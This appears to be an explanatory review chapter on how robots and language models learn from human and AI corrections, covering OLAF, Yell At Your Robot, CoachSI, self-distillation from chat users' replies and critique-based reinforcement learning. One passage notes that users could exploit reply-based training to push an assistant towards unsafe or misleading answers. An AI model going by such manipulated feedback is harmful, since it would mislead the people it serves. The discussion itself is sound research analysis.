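Liu and colleagues emphasise that detailed remarks gave an average gain of 17.8 percentage points. But GPT-4 achieved 9.4 of those points without any input from the user. It had information about the task and the positions of the objects, which was often enough to produce a better movement. The user's remarks added fairly little on the coffee machine task. They helped much more with the square nut, where GPT-4 barely improved the movement without them and a detailed remark added another 15 points.

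Short remarks improved on GPT-4's unaided performance by only two points on average. This is discouraging for casual correction, because people in a kitchen are more likely to say something short than to give a direction along a particular axis. A computer science student with no robotics experience typed the corrections in these experiments. The simulator also gave GPT-4 the exact position of every object, which a robot in a real kitchen would have to estimate.

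Liu and colleagues also tested OLAF on a real arm, with two tasks that each involved moving two objects. In these tests the person could also take over and steer the arm, so the results do not isolate the effect of words. OLAF succeeded in 73.5% of attempts at the first task and 70.6% at the second, compared with 35.3% and 52.9% for a policy that learned from the same attempts without rewriting. The policy without rewriting had learned its earlier mistakes along with how people recovered from them. If the robot had dropped a tin during practice, the policy might drop it again in the same place and be unable to pick it up.

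Some of OLAF's advantage may therefore come from keeping mistakes out of the training data, whatever replaces them. A comparison in the simulator, with steering allowed, supports this. Liu and colleagues tried an existing method called Sirius, which uses no language and gives little weight to the moments just before a person intervenes. Its average success rate over the four tasks works out at 87.4%, and adding OLAF raised it to 88.3%. Once a robot has a human demonstration of the right movement and has stopped imitating the wrong one, the person's remark adds very little.

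### A robot that began to correct itself

*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids the need to translate spoken corrections into movements. It uses a two-armed robot controlled by a policy with two levels. The upper level takes in the last few seconds of pictures from four cameras and outputs an instruction, such as "pick up the bag", about every four seconds. The lower level moves the arms based on that instruction, the current pictures and the position of the joints. Because the upper level outputs ordinary language, a spoken correction is already an example of what it should have produced.

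Operators made the original training data by saying aloud what they were about to do and then doing it by remote control, while speech recognition turned their words into text. They pressed one foot pedal for an ordinary instruction and another for a correction, which let the researchers discard the data recorded just before each correction, for the same reason that OLAF rewrites such data. The operators also watched the robot, noted when they wanted to tell it to adjust something, and recorded demonstrations of those adjustments, so the lower level could already respond to remarks such as "move the left arm towards me" before anybody corrected it.

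To correct the robot, a person says "stop", or the more polite "pardon", and then gives the correction. The lower level temporarily follows the person's words instead of the upper level's instruction. The system also saves the words with the camera images from that moment and from the two seconds before the interruption. Including those two seconds allows for human reaction time, as OLAF's rewriting does, so that the robot can learn to make the correction when the trouble starts.

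After a round of corrections, Shi and colleagues fine-tuned the upper level on the new and original data together and kept the lower level's weights fixed. The saved corrections don't record how the arms should have moved, so the lower level couldn't be trained on them. If this robot carried mugs, its upper level could learn when to issue the command "keep it upright", but fine-tuning would not make the robot any better at holding a mug upright.

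The robot collected a modest amount of new data. For the bag-packing task, it collected 2,028 corrected stretches over three rounds, about 5% as many as the original data contained. The proportions for the other two tasks were 4% and 11%.

Shi and colleagues tested each version of the system 20 times on each task. In bag packing, the robot put a marker pen, a tape holder and a sponge into a small plastic bag. In trail mix preparation, it scooped up to three ingredients into a bag, and in plate cleaning, it wiped twelve gummy sweets off a plate. The researchers scored each stage of a task separately. For each task, the table lists the success rate at each stage before any correction, then the range of gains across the stages in percentage points.

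| Task | No corrections, by stage | Gain with live corrections | Gain after fine-tuning, nobody speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing | One item 65%, two items 20%, three items 0% | 25 to 50 | 20 to 45 |
| Trail mix | One ingredient 55%, two 35%, three 20% | 30 to 45 | 15 to 20 |
| Plate cleaning | Plate and sponge ready 85%, sweets wiped off 60% | 15 to 25 | 15 to 25 |

The project page for *Yell At Your Robot* reports an average gain of 20% per stage from fine-tuning. With 20 trials, a gain of 15 points means three more successes, which could easily be luck. The stages of a task are also not independent, because a robot that drops the first item also fails the two-item and three-item stages. Still, luck is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because performance rose in all three tasks and the robot had never packed all three items without help before fine-tuning.

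Fine-tuning also changed the instructions that the robot's upper level gave the lower level. The original data included plenty of corrections, but the upper level hardly ever issued one before fine-tuning. Afterwards, it issued "open the gripper wider" before a second attempt at grasping something and "wiggle" when an item got caught on the bag. On the plate, it more often sent the sponge to areas it had missed. These changes are better evidence of learning than the success rates alone, because they show what the robot did differently and match what people had been telling it.

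The robot remained clumsy even with a person correcting it live, and packed all three items in no more than half of its trials. Shi and colleagues conclude that further progress has to come from the lower level, since the upper level already did nearly as well on its own as a human would in its place. The people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics, but they had operated the robot by remote control to make the training data. Unlike a visitor to the kitchen, they probably knew which remarks it would respond to.

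Newer robots still use this arrangement, with a much more capable lower level. In Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), a person talked a robot through cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Without help, the robot did part of the task after some false starts, but it did much better when somebody told it each step. After several coached runs, Physical Intelligence used the spoken steps to fine-tune an upper level, which then gave the steps itself. Most of these remarks were instructions rather than corrections, but they changed the weights in the same way. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise fine-tuned a robot policy on coached successes so that it could work without its coach, which was another AI model.

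### Learning from a chat user's next message

Chat assistants receive corrections constantly, because many people reply to a poor answer by saying what was wrong with it. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues train models on these replies in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), without asking anybody to rate an answer or write a better one. A model can often fix its answer once the complaint is in its context, so they use the model that sees the complaint to teach the same model without it, which is a form of self-distillation.

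In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO as the answer. The assistant replies "YES, water is wet." The user then types "I said YES or NO only." The method goes back over the assistant's answer one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. It calculates the probability of each token twice, first with the conversation as it stood and then with the user's complaint added to the request. A line in the prompt describes the complaint as a future message that should guide the answer. The difference between the two logarithms is the training signal for that token:

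$$A=\log p(\text{token with follow-up})-\log p(\text{token without follow-up})$$

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer. If the complaint makes a token less likely, A is negative and training lowers that token's probability. If A is positive, training raises it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has a 0.20 probability of putting a comma after "YES", and that this falls to 0.02 once the complaint is in the context. Then A = log 0.02 − log 0.20, or about −2.3 in natural logarithms, a strong push against the comma. The probability of the word "YES" might rise slightly, from 0.60 to 0.66, for an A of about 0.1. The method therefore penalizes the part of the answer that caused the trouble and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. Nobody has to supply the correct answer, because the probability that the comma loses goes to the alternatives, and the most likely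 one is to stop after "YES".

Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, on average, these updates reduce a KL divergence between the student and the teacher. It is the reverse of the divergence defined earlier, because it counts each token as often as the student would choose it, not the teacher. If the only choices after "YES" are a comma and the end of the answer, the student's probabilities are 0.20 and 0.80 and the teacher's are 0.02 and 0.98. The divergence is then

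$$0.20\log\frac{0.20}{0.02}+0.80\log\frac{0.80}{0.98}\approx 0.30$$

Most of the penalty comes from the comma, which the student uses fairly often and the teacher almost never uses. This suits corrections, which are mostly about things an assistant already does and should stop doing.

The method involves no reward model, but Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it indirectly maximises a hidden reward, meaning how much the user values the answer. Averaged over the replies a user might give, they calculate that the signal for a whole answer equals

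$$r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y)$$

where x is the conversation, y is the answer, r is the reward and Z is a normalising term. The calculation assumes that users tend to choose replies that bring more reward, and that the model treats a reply as a Bayesian reasoner would, as evidence about which answer came before it.

The paper describes these assumptions as idealised, and the one about Bayesian reasoning fits the example badly. "I said YES or NO only" is good evidence that the assistant has just given too long an answer. A Bayesian reasoner would think the comma more likely after reading the complaint, but the method works only if the comma becomes less likely. Z also depends on the answer, so the answer with the highest signal need not be the one with the highest reward. The method probably works because the prompt tells the model to use the complaint as guidance and the model is good at following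 such instructions. If so, how well it works has to be tested by experiment.

### Gains and losses on real conversations

For their main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a subset of a large public collection of real conversations called WildChat. It contains about 3% of WildChat's conversations, chosen because users seem dissatisfied or ask for changes. The researchers removed conversations with no follow-up message, which left 14,000 conversations with about 50,000 exchanges. Each exchange consists of the conversation so far, an answer and the user's next message.

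The follow-ups were all typed, but they came from real people who didn't know they were teaching anything, which makes them closer to casual correction than most research data. However, these people were responding to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so each model in the experiment learned from complaints about another model's answers.

The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen3 and two versions of Olmo 3, all fairly small language models, and tested each one before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge language model rates the tested model's answers above those of a reference model. IFEval checks whether answers follow explicit instructions, such as a word limit. ArenaHard-v2 has hard prompts, which are mostly mathematics and coding, and creative prompts, which test writing. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The last row of the table comes from a separate run on unfiltered conversations.

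| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard | ArenaHard-v2, creative | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
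| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered data | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

The clearest gain is on AlpacaEval 2.0, where every model improved. Qwen3-4B, the smallest, gained 8.2 points, by far the most. But it lost 1.2 points on hard prompts, more than a tenth of its original score. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the method works best when a model is already good at interpreting what users mean, and that smaller models get a weaker signal. That may explain Qwen3-4B's loss on hard prompts, but not its large gain on AlpacaEval 2.0.

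Many of the other changes are too small to mean much. IFEval contains 541 prompts, so the 0.2-point rise for one of the Olmo models is one prompt. Overall, training on users' replies made the answers more appealing to a judge, made the Qwen models slightly better at following instructions, and changed most other abilities little. Three further tests of truthfulness and common sense showed no meaningful change for Qwen3-8B.

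The useful part of the 14,000 conversations was the users' replies. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested whether reading more conversations could by itself explain the models' improvement by training Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the same data. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. The answers were evidently worse than what the model could already write, and users had complained in more than half of the conversations.

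The unfiltered run used a random sample of WildChat, the same size as the filtered set, in which many follow-ups are unrelated to the answer before them. Qwen3-8B still gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.6 on IFEval, roughly half its gains from the filtered data. But it lost 0.6 points on hard prompts, where the filtered data had improved its score.

The formula helps explain why so much irrelevant text did so little damage. In one example, a user asks for a friendly email to a teammate and then types "What is 27*4?" The question makes no word of the email more or less likely, so A is close to zero for every word and the weights hardly change. When a user instead responds to the draft by asking for a formal tone, A is strongly negative for words such as "Hey" and "Just". Training then makes the model more formal when somebody next asks for help with a work email, although this user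 may have wanted only one formal message.

### Adapting to one user

A company could also use the method to fit an assistant to a single person. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested this with simulated users. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries, and the larger Qwen3-8B played a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. The simulated user replied briefly to each summary, and the assistant's weights changed as the replies came in. Qwen3-8B also judged new summaries from the trained assistant against summaries from the original one. The trained assistant won more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges and more than 95% after 200.

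The model's style changed quickly, but the setup made that easy. The simulated user had one fixed preference, mentioned it every time and commented on nothing else. The same model, with the same description of the user, also acted as the judge, and it was told to consider style and ignore factual accuracy. The experiment shows that 50 short replies can change a model's style a lot in a consistent direction. A real person's remarks would be less frequent and less consistent, so they would probably take longer to have the same effect.

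The researchers also gave the original assistant a full description of the user's taste in its context, which is the best a saved note could do. The assistant that had learned from replies did as well as this version, and sometimes better. So for style, changing the weights can work at least as well as an ideal note, and nobody has to write the note. But the new weights suit only one user, so a company with millions of users would have to store separate changes for each, or train one model on everyone's replies and lose the personal fit.

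In a longer experiment, Qwen3-8B learned three preferences in turn over 1,500 exchanges. One was a dislike of filler praise such as "Good question." Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the simulated user and judge because smaller models were too unreliable for these preferences. The assistant kept the earlier preferences while it learned the later ones. The three preferences were compatible, but the method can also undo a preference when the user's taste reverses.

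That flexibility also leaves the method open to misuse, as Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge. It ignores irrelevant replies but cannot tell a well-meant correction from an attempt to push the assistant towards unsafe or misleading answers. They suggest, but did not test, adding principles to the prompt that contains the user's reply, so that the teacher can take them into account when interpreting the reply.

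## Does the improvement remain when the corrections stop?

Training can make a language model better at fixing its answers after a correction, but that skill doesn't help when no one is correcting it. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, trained a model with written critiques and tested it without them. The most obvious training method usually gave no extra improvement in the model's unaided answers, but two fairly simple changes helped a lot, at least on puzzles.

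The corrector in these experiments was a large language model, Qwen3-235B, which read each answer and wrote a critique of up to 200 words, far longer and more careful than a passing remark. The learner was a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B.

### Better second answers, but not better first ones

Each round of training had two turns. The model answered a question, received a critique, and answered again with the question, its first answer and the critique in its context. If $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the rewards for the two answers, ordinary multi-turn training maximises the expected total:

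$$J_{\text{multi}}=\mathbb{E}[r_0+r_1]$$

But users usually want a good answer straight away, so Song and colleagues care about the single-turn objective, which is the expected reward when the model sees only the question:

$$J_{\text{single}}=\mathbb{E}[r_0]$$

A model can raise its total score across first and second answers without getting better at first answers. Suppose it gets 35% of first answers and 64% of second answers right, for an average total of 0.99. Raising the second figure to 84% adds 0.20 to the total but nothing to the single-turn objective, which counts only first answers. What the model learns from a second answer is also tied to a context that includes a critique, and that context no longer occurs once the critiques stop.

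Song and colleagues tested this with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives the percentage of correct answers without a critique before the arrow and with one after it. In Knights and Knaves, the model works out which of five islanders always lie. In Shortest Path, it finds a route through a small grid or reports that none exists. In Binary Matrix, it finds each cell's distance to the nearest zero. MATH500 and AIME24 are sets of competition mathematics problems.

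| Task | Before training | GRPO, no critiques | Multi-turn GRPO | With self-distillation | With critique prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 → 11.9 | 37.3 | 35.2 → 63.6 | 80.2 → 89.6 | 88.0 → 91.0 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 → 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 → 83.6 | 83.0 → 89.2 | 90.5 → 97.6 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 → 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 → 97.8 | 97.6 → 98.9 | 97.8 → 99.3 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 → 58.3 | 52.6 | 52.3 → 69.2 | 54.8 → 72.5 | 56.7 → 77.1 |
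| AIME24 | 2.5 → 4.2 | 5.8 | 2.5 → 14.2 | 8.8 → 18.5 | 8.3 → 25.0 |

Multi-turn training improved first answers on Knights and Knaves from 5.8% to 35.2%. But training without any critiques did just as well, so the critiques added nothing to the model's unaided performance. The same model got 63.6% right when given a critique, so its higher accuracy depended on having one.

Oddly, the two versions of GRPO produced almost exactly the same share of correct first answers on Shortest Path. Song and colleagues noticed that the model trained without critiques had got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid, which would explain its score if about 38% of the test grids have no route. It would also explain the multi-turn model's score if that model answered "infeasible" first and solved the puzzle only after the critique.

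Binary Matrix is an exception. Multi-turn training raised accuracy on first answers to 95.0%, compared with 12.5% for training without critiques. The same weights produce both the first answer and the one after a critique, so a skill the model practises after critiques can sometimes carry over to first attempts. That evidently happened here, but there is no obvious way to predict which tasks will show the same effect.

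### Two remedies

The first remedy is a form of self-distillation. As before, the model answers, receives a critique and answers again. Training then raises the probability of a good second answer given only the original question. The prompt includes an instruction not to mention the critique or the earlier attempt, because accepting a criticism would make no sense in a reply to the original question alone.

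Kleine Buening and colleagues, who worked with chat users' complaints, score the words of the original answer and never generate a new one, whereas Song and colleagues train on the new answer and need a reward that measures its quality. A program can check the answer to a puzzle, but an email to a colleague has no single right answer, so for creative writing Song and colleagues had to use a language model as the judge. Self-distillation raised the average score for first attempts at stories from 4.2 to 8.8 out of ten, compared with 6.4 for multi-turn training.

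The other remedy trains the model to predict the critique. Given a question and its own answer, the model learns to produce the critic's words. This training runs alongside ordinary multi-turn training. At first it is hard to see why it should improve answers, since nobody shows the model a better one.

Song and colleagues explain this by how little information rewards carry when a model almost always fails. If a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of attempts succeed, they calculate that it takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon_0$ attempts to estimate reliably which way even one aspect of the weights should move. On Binary Matrix, where the model began with a success rate of 0.1%, that is about a thousand attempts. But the model can learn something from a critique after every failure. This part of the theory covers only the early stage of training, in a simplified model, and it doesn't prove that predicting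 critiques leads to higher rewards. The experiments are better evidence, since critique prediction gave the best first answers on all three puzzles.

A model that can predict critiques can also criticise its own answers when nobody is there to correct it. Song and colleagues let the model do this for up to five rounds. Its accuracy rose further, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

But the puzzle results may not be typical. On MATH500, the two remedies beat training without critiques by only 2.2 and 4.1 percentage points. In *MulFeRL*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried critique prediction on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, with 4,000 mathematics problems. The model averaged 39.1% over eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and general reasoning, slightly below the 39.6% it averaged with plain GRPO. Li and colleagues were promoting their own method, which scored 46.3%, so they had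 less reason to optimise a competing one. Still, critique prediction's large gains have so far appeared on puzzles much like those the model practised on.

### When every corrected answer is right

In self-distillation, good critiques can also leave the model with nothing to learn from. If all the answers in a GRPO group are right, each answer's score equals the group's average. The differences that drive the update are then zero, so the weights don't change. The same happens if all the answers are wrong.

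Suppose each corrected answer has a probability $p$ of being right, and training compares $N$ of them with their own average. The probability that the group teaches nothing is

$$p^N+(1-p)^N$$

Song and colleagues used groups of eight answers. The model learns nothing from a group in which all eight succeed or all eight fail. If corrected answers succeed 50% of the time, this happens in less than 1% of groups. At 95%, it happens in about two-thirds of them ($0.95^8+0.05^8 \approx 0.66$), and at 99%, in 92%. So the better the critiques work, the less the model learns from them, even if it still gets most first answers wrong.

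The repair is to compare the corrected answers with the average of the first attempts:

$$A_i=R(\text{corrected answer}_i)-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R(\text{first answer}_j)$$

Here $R$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and training makes an answer more likely when its $A$ is positive. If two of the eight first attempts were right and all eight corrected answers are, each corrected answer gets an $A$ of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 instead of zero. This value shrinks only as first attempts improve, and it reaches zero when all eight are right and the model no longer needs the corrections. In Song and colleagues' tests on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics, this version clearly beat the usual comparison.

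In theory, training should reweight each corrected answer by the ratio of its probability without the critique to its probability with it. Over a long answer, those two probabilities can be very different. On AIME24 problems, the average gap was a factor of about $e^{142}$, a number with more than sixty digits. Song and colleagues left the reweighting out, which biases the updates somewhat but made training more stable.

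Li and colleagues deal with the same problem differently. When a critique turns a group of failures into a group of successes, their method compares the successes with the earlier failures.

### Gains that have nothing to do with the correction

An improvement that remains after the corrections stop may have a cause other than the corrections. For example, in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics by self-distillation, with a teacher that could see a worked solution. Qwen3 has a "thinking" mode, which users can switch on or off, that lets it reason at length before it answers. The largest lasting gains came when a teacher with thinking on taught a student with thinking off.

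The students apparently improved by picking up some of the teacher's thinking habits, and the worked solution mattered little. With the medium-sized model, students whose teacher saw only the problem finished 15 percentage points ahead of students whose teacher also saw the solution. Without that comparison, the solution would have seemed to explain the improvement.

This mistake doesn't undermine the puzzle results, because Song and colleagues' multi-turn model saw critiques and made second attempts too. To be sure that a correction caused a gain, researchers must run the same training without it, and many studies skip this step.

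Qiu and Agarwal also ran a small experiment on corrections. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, found the mistake in a wrong solution and wrote an instruction for repairing it. The teacher used the instruction and the worked solution to write a corrected continuation for the student to train on. The student became steadily better at predicting such corrections on questions it hadn't seen. But when it had to continue from a mistake by itself, it did no better than a student trained with ordinary self-distillation. Compared with no training, training only on corrections lowered average scores on five competition benchmarks by 7.3 points for the medium model and 2.4 for the largest one.

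This task differed from critique prediction, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Song and colleagues trained their model to predict a critic's objections and also rewarded it for right answers, while Qiu and Agarwal trained their student model to predict the repaired text, with no reward for right answers. Qiu and Agarwal's experiment was also tiny, with 20 or 25 test questions, and the original model already got about nine in ten of those right. The experiment suggests that a model can learn to predict a correction without being able to use it, but it can't show how often this happens.

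### A robot that learned to carry on

CoachSI, the robot training method by Tao and colleagues, has unusually good comparisons of this kind. It uses simulated kitchens and tasks with several steps, such as putting a croissant in a pan and then turning on the stove. The robot's policy, a public model called OpenWAM, had a 79.2% success rate on single steps but often stalled partway through longer tasks. Tao and colleagues count a stall when no part of the task changes status for 320 time steps. If the instruction stayed the same, 97% of stalled attempts made no progress in the next 320 time steps either.

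The coach is an AI model that can interpret images. Before each short stretch of movement, it looks at three camera views and a list of the task's steps, and picks the first unfinished step. The robot then receives an instruction for that step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove", in place of the full task. The coach never controls the arm. When the robot stalls, the instruction also acts as a correction, because it tells the robot what to do instead of what it is failing at.

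Tao and colleagues let the coached robot practise and kept the 694 attempts that succeeded. They then applied hindsight relabelling, replacing the coach's words in the record with the original task instruction. In the training data, the robot appears to have heard the whole task once and carried it out. Fine-tuning on these records therefore trains the robot to link the coached behaviour to the instruction it will hear when no coach is present.

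Each version attempted 18 tasks in 20 new kitchens, three times each, for a total of 1,080 attempts. The fine-tuned versions all trained on the same number of samples. Four-fifths of those samples were human demonstrations, identical across the fine-tuned versions, and the table lists the source of the remaining fifth.

| Version | Coach present in the test | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | No | 47.4% |
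| Original policy | Yes | 41.9% |
| Fine-tuned on more human demonstrations | No | 49.4% |
| Fine-tuned on its own uncoached successes | No | 51.9% |
| Fine-tuned on coached successes, not relabelled | No | 51.7% |
| Fine-tuned on relabelled successes, coach used cameras | No | 56.8% |
| Fine-tuned on relabelled successes, coach read the simulator's data | No | 59.3% |

The headline result, a rise from 47.4% to 59.3%, came with a coach that read a text description of where everything was, which a coach in a real kitchen wouldn't have. The more realistic figure is 56.8%, with a coach that used only the cameras. That is still 4.9 points better than practising alone, though the uncertainty is large (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 9.5).

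Relabelling matters most for whether the robot depends on the coach. When the policy trained on the same coached successes without relabelling, each stretch of movement kept the coach's words as its label, and success fell to 51.7%, no better than practice without a coach. The movements and kitchens were the same with and without relabelling. Only the labels differed, so they accounted for the whole advantage of coaching.

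The original policy surprisingly did worse with the coach's help during the test. Overall success fell by 5.5 points, even though the robot completed 28.7% of the attempts it would have failed alone, which should have added about 15 points. The robot must therefore have failed about 43% of the attempts it had completed alone. Some of that could be chance, if a repeated attempt doesn't always turn out the same way. Tao and colleagues attribute the drop to the coach redirecting a robot that was already doing fine. Fine-tuning avoided this harm because they threw away the failed attempts.

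### Which words help a stalled robot?

To find out what the coach's words contributed, Tao and colleagues restarted 500 stalled attempts by two robot policies from the point where each had stalled. Naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it within 320 time steps, but this raised the success rate by only 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to about 13%. Most of the robots stayed stalled for at least that long, so the researchers' claim that a single instruction "resolves" the stall is too strong.

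The robot responded to the content of the remark, not just to the new wording. On 228 of the stalled attempts, Tao and colleagues tried a paraphrase of the original task, which gave the robot no new information. The paraphrase added 1.3 points, which could be chance, and naming the correct next step added 9.4 points more than that. When they named the wrong step, the robot completed the whole task less often than when the instruction was left unchanged.

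These two controls cover only what happens during coaching. They show that the right words can produce successful attempts to learn from, but Tao and colleagues didn't fine-tune separate policies on attempts coached with paraphrases or wrong steps. The closest comparison is the policy trained on its own successes, which did clearly worse.

Fine-tuning mainly taught the robot what to do next. It changed only the part of the policy that predicts how the scene will develop, not the part that turns those predictions into movements. Within the first 320 time steps, 41.5% of attempts had completed a first step, up from 23.9%. The success rate rose on 14 of the 18 tasks. It went from 18.3% to 70.0% for filling a kettle, and from 41.7% to 86.7% for heating a mug. The gains were generally larger on tasks where coaching had produced successes that the robot couldn't achieve alone (a correlation of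 0.70). The improvement carried over to new kitchens, but the robot had practised all 18 tasks with the coach, so the test doesn't establish whether it would carry over to new tasks.

### How this differs from human dependence

The guidance hypothesis attributes a learner's dependence on a coach to how often the coach speaks. In these AI systems, dependence has more to do with which prompt the improved behavior is paired with in training. The robot's coach chose an instruction for every stretch of movement in both versions of the training data, but the robot kept the improvement without the coach only when the researchers paired those movements with the original instruction. Song and colleagues' multi-turn and self-distilled models both routinely received critiques and differed in whether training paired the good second answer with the question alone.

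An engineer can correct the robot as often as practice requires and edit the remarks out of the record afterwards, but no coach can delete a remark from a person's memory. A trainee waiter who levels a mug because a colleague said "it's tilting" remembers the remark along with the movement. A human coach can only speak less and hope that the waiter begins to notice the tilt first. Even *Yell At Your Robot*, which used real speech, relied on being able to choose what to pair with each remark in the training data.

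The rule has exceptions. The multi-turn model did very well on Binary Matrix without critiques, although much of its training had included them. Li and colleagues also leave the feedback in the context when they train on corrected answers, yet their model improved a great deal on tests without feedback. This may be partly because their method trains on the question alone whenever some first attempts succeed. When all of them fail, it can also make those failed answers less likely in response to the question alone. Training on the input without feedback is the safest way to make a lesson last, but lessons learned in one context sometimes carry over to another.

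### When the old guidance comes back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Returns* that a model that has absorbed some advice often does worse when given that advice again. They trained models to do without guidance that a teacher model could see, such as a prompt for answering medical questions or hints for a simple game. Then they put the guidance back. In 8 of the 14 combinations of model and task they tested, the trained model did noticeably worse with the guidance than without it, an effect they call context-induced degradation.

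The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Before training, the guidance raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%. After training, it scored 74.8% without the guidance, so it had learned what the guidance taught. But when Wang and colleagues showed it the guidance again, its accuracy dropped to 65.3%, well below its score with the same guidance before training.

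They also measure harm, the probability that the model gets a question wrong with the guidance when it got the same question right without it. For this model it was 15.7%. It reached 41.2% on FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into a hole, but that number overstates the harm done by the guidance. The model chose its moves partly at random and played each game once with the guidance and once without, so it would have lost some of the repeated games anyway. The fall in its win rate, from 63.8% to 52.6%, is a better measure. On the medical questions the model always gave its most probable answer, so this kind of chance played no part.

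This probably happens because the self-distillation objective doesn't constrain what the model does when guidance is present, so that behaviour drifts as the weights change. If the robot with the coffee had learned to hold the mug level this way, a person who said "keep it upright" out of habit might cause a spill.

Wang and colleagues' fix, No-Context Anchoring, adds a penalty when the model's answers differ between the two situations:

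$$\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_{\text{without}}\,\|\,q_{\text{with}}\big)$$

The two $q$ terms are the model's probabilities for its answers without and with the guidance, and $\beta$, usually 0.5, sets the strength of the penalty. Each update treats the answers without guidance as fixed, so the penalty can only pull the guided answers towards the unguided ones. When the guidance is removed, the probability of a right answer changes on average by no more than the square root of half the average divergence, so an average divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.10.

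The penalty reduced harm in 12 of the 14 configurations, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 percentage points. On the medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B now scored 74.7% without the guidance and 75.3% with it, and harm fell to 1.6%. Wang and colleagues did each training run only once, so some of the smaller differences may not replicate.

The fix has a drawback when the model hasn't fully learned what the hints teach. In one FrozenLake configuration, a small model that had learned from a larger one still benefited from the hints, winning 86.5% of the time with them and 73.4% without. Anchoring taught it to disregard the hints while they were still useful. Its win rate with hints fell to 70.1%, and its win rate without them rose by only 1.1 points.

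### Doing without old corrections and responding to new ones

That result points to two abilities that are easy to confuse, independence (doing the right thing without an old correction) and responsiveness (changing course when a new one arrives). A good kitchen robot needs both, so that it carries a mug level without being told but still tips it when somebody says "pour it down the sink". A robot that had become independent but stopped being responsive would pass every retention test, even though people could no longer correct it.

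The models' second answers in Song and colleagues' study give some idea of whether learning to do without critiques makes a model less responsive to them. On Knights and Knaves, the self-distilled model gained only 9.4 points from a critique, compared with 28.4 for the multi-turn model, but it also had far fewer mistakes to fix. A fairer measure is the share of wrong first answers that became right, which can be estimated by assuming that right answers stayed right. That share was 47% for the self-distilled model and 44% for the multi-turn one on Knights and Knaves, and 39% and 35% on MATH500. On Shortest Path the self-distilled model did much worse, at 36% against 73%, although the few grids it still got wrong were probably the hardest. The model that predicted critiques did worse than the multi-turn model only on Knights and Knaves. There is no consistent sign that these models stopped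 responding to critiques.

*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that learned to revise its own work. At first it would write a wrong solution, detect the error and start again. After self-distillation it avoided many of those errors on its first attempt and needed about half as much text. It still gained 5.3% when allowed to revise, so it had kept the ability to correct itself but used it less often.

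The evidence from ordinary training is less encouraging. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) compared language models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. It measured how well they adapted when the context contained new information that should change their answers. Instruction tuning made the models significantly worse at this in 35 of 76 comparisons across models and tasks, and better in 7. The tuned models could still use examples in the context to do a task well, but their usual behaviour was harder to change. Instruction tuning is much broader than training on corrections, so this only hints at what many rounds of correction might do.

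More training can also restore some flexibility. Kleine Buening and colleagues simulated a user who preferred short, casual summaries for 250 exchanges, then switched to detailed, professional ones. The assistant soon reversed its style, but this is still a slow way to adapt because it takes repeated complaints and changes to the weights. A user who wants one long summary on Tuesday needs the assistant to comply at once and go back to short ones on Wednesday.

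No-Context Anchoring could make this immediate responsiveness worse, since it rewards a model for giving the same answer with or without the guidance. Wang and colleagues applied it only to guidance the model was supposed to have absorbed, and it helped one model keep more of its accuracy on a task outside its training. But they didn't test remarks that contradict the old guidance. For the mug, such a test would mean training the robot until it no longer needs to be told "keep it upright", then asking it to pour.

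## How often should an AI system be corrected?

The frequency of correction can mean three things: the share of a system's attempts that somebody corrects, the time between updates to its weights, or how often it acts with nobody there to correct it. A household robot's owner might correct it aloud on every trip from the kitchen, but the robot would learn from those corrections only once a month, when its maker updates the weights.

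Engineers can set each of these separately. No single rate suits every task, but a corrector can often stay silent much of the time without losing much.

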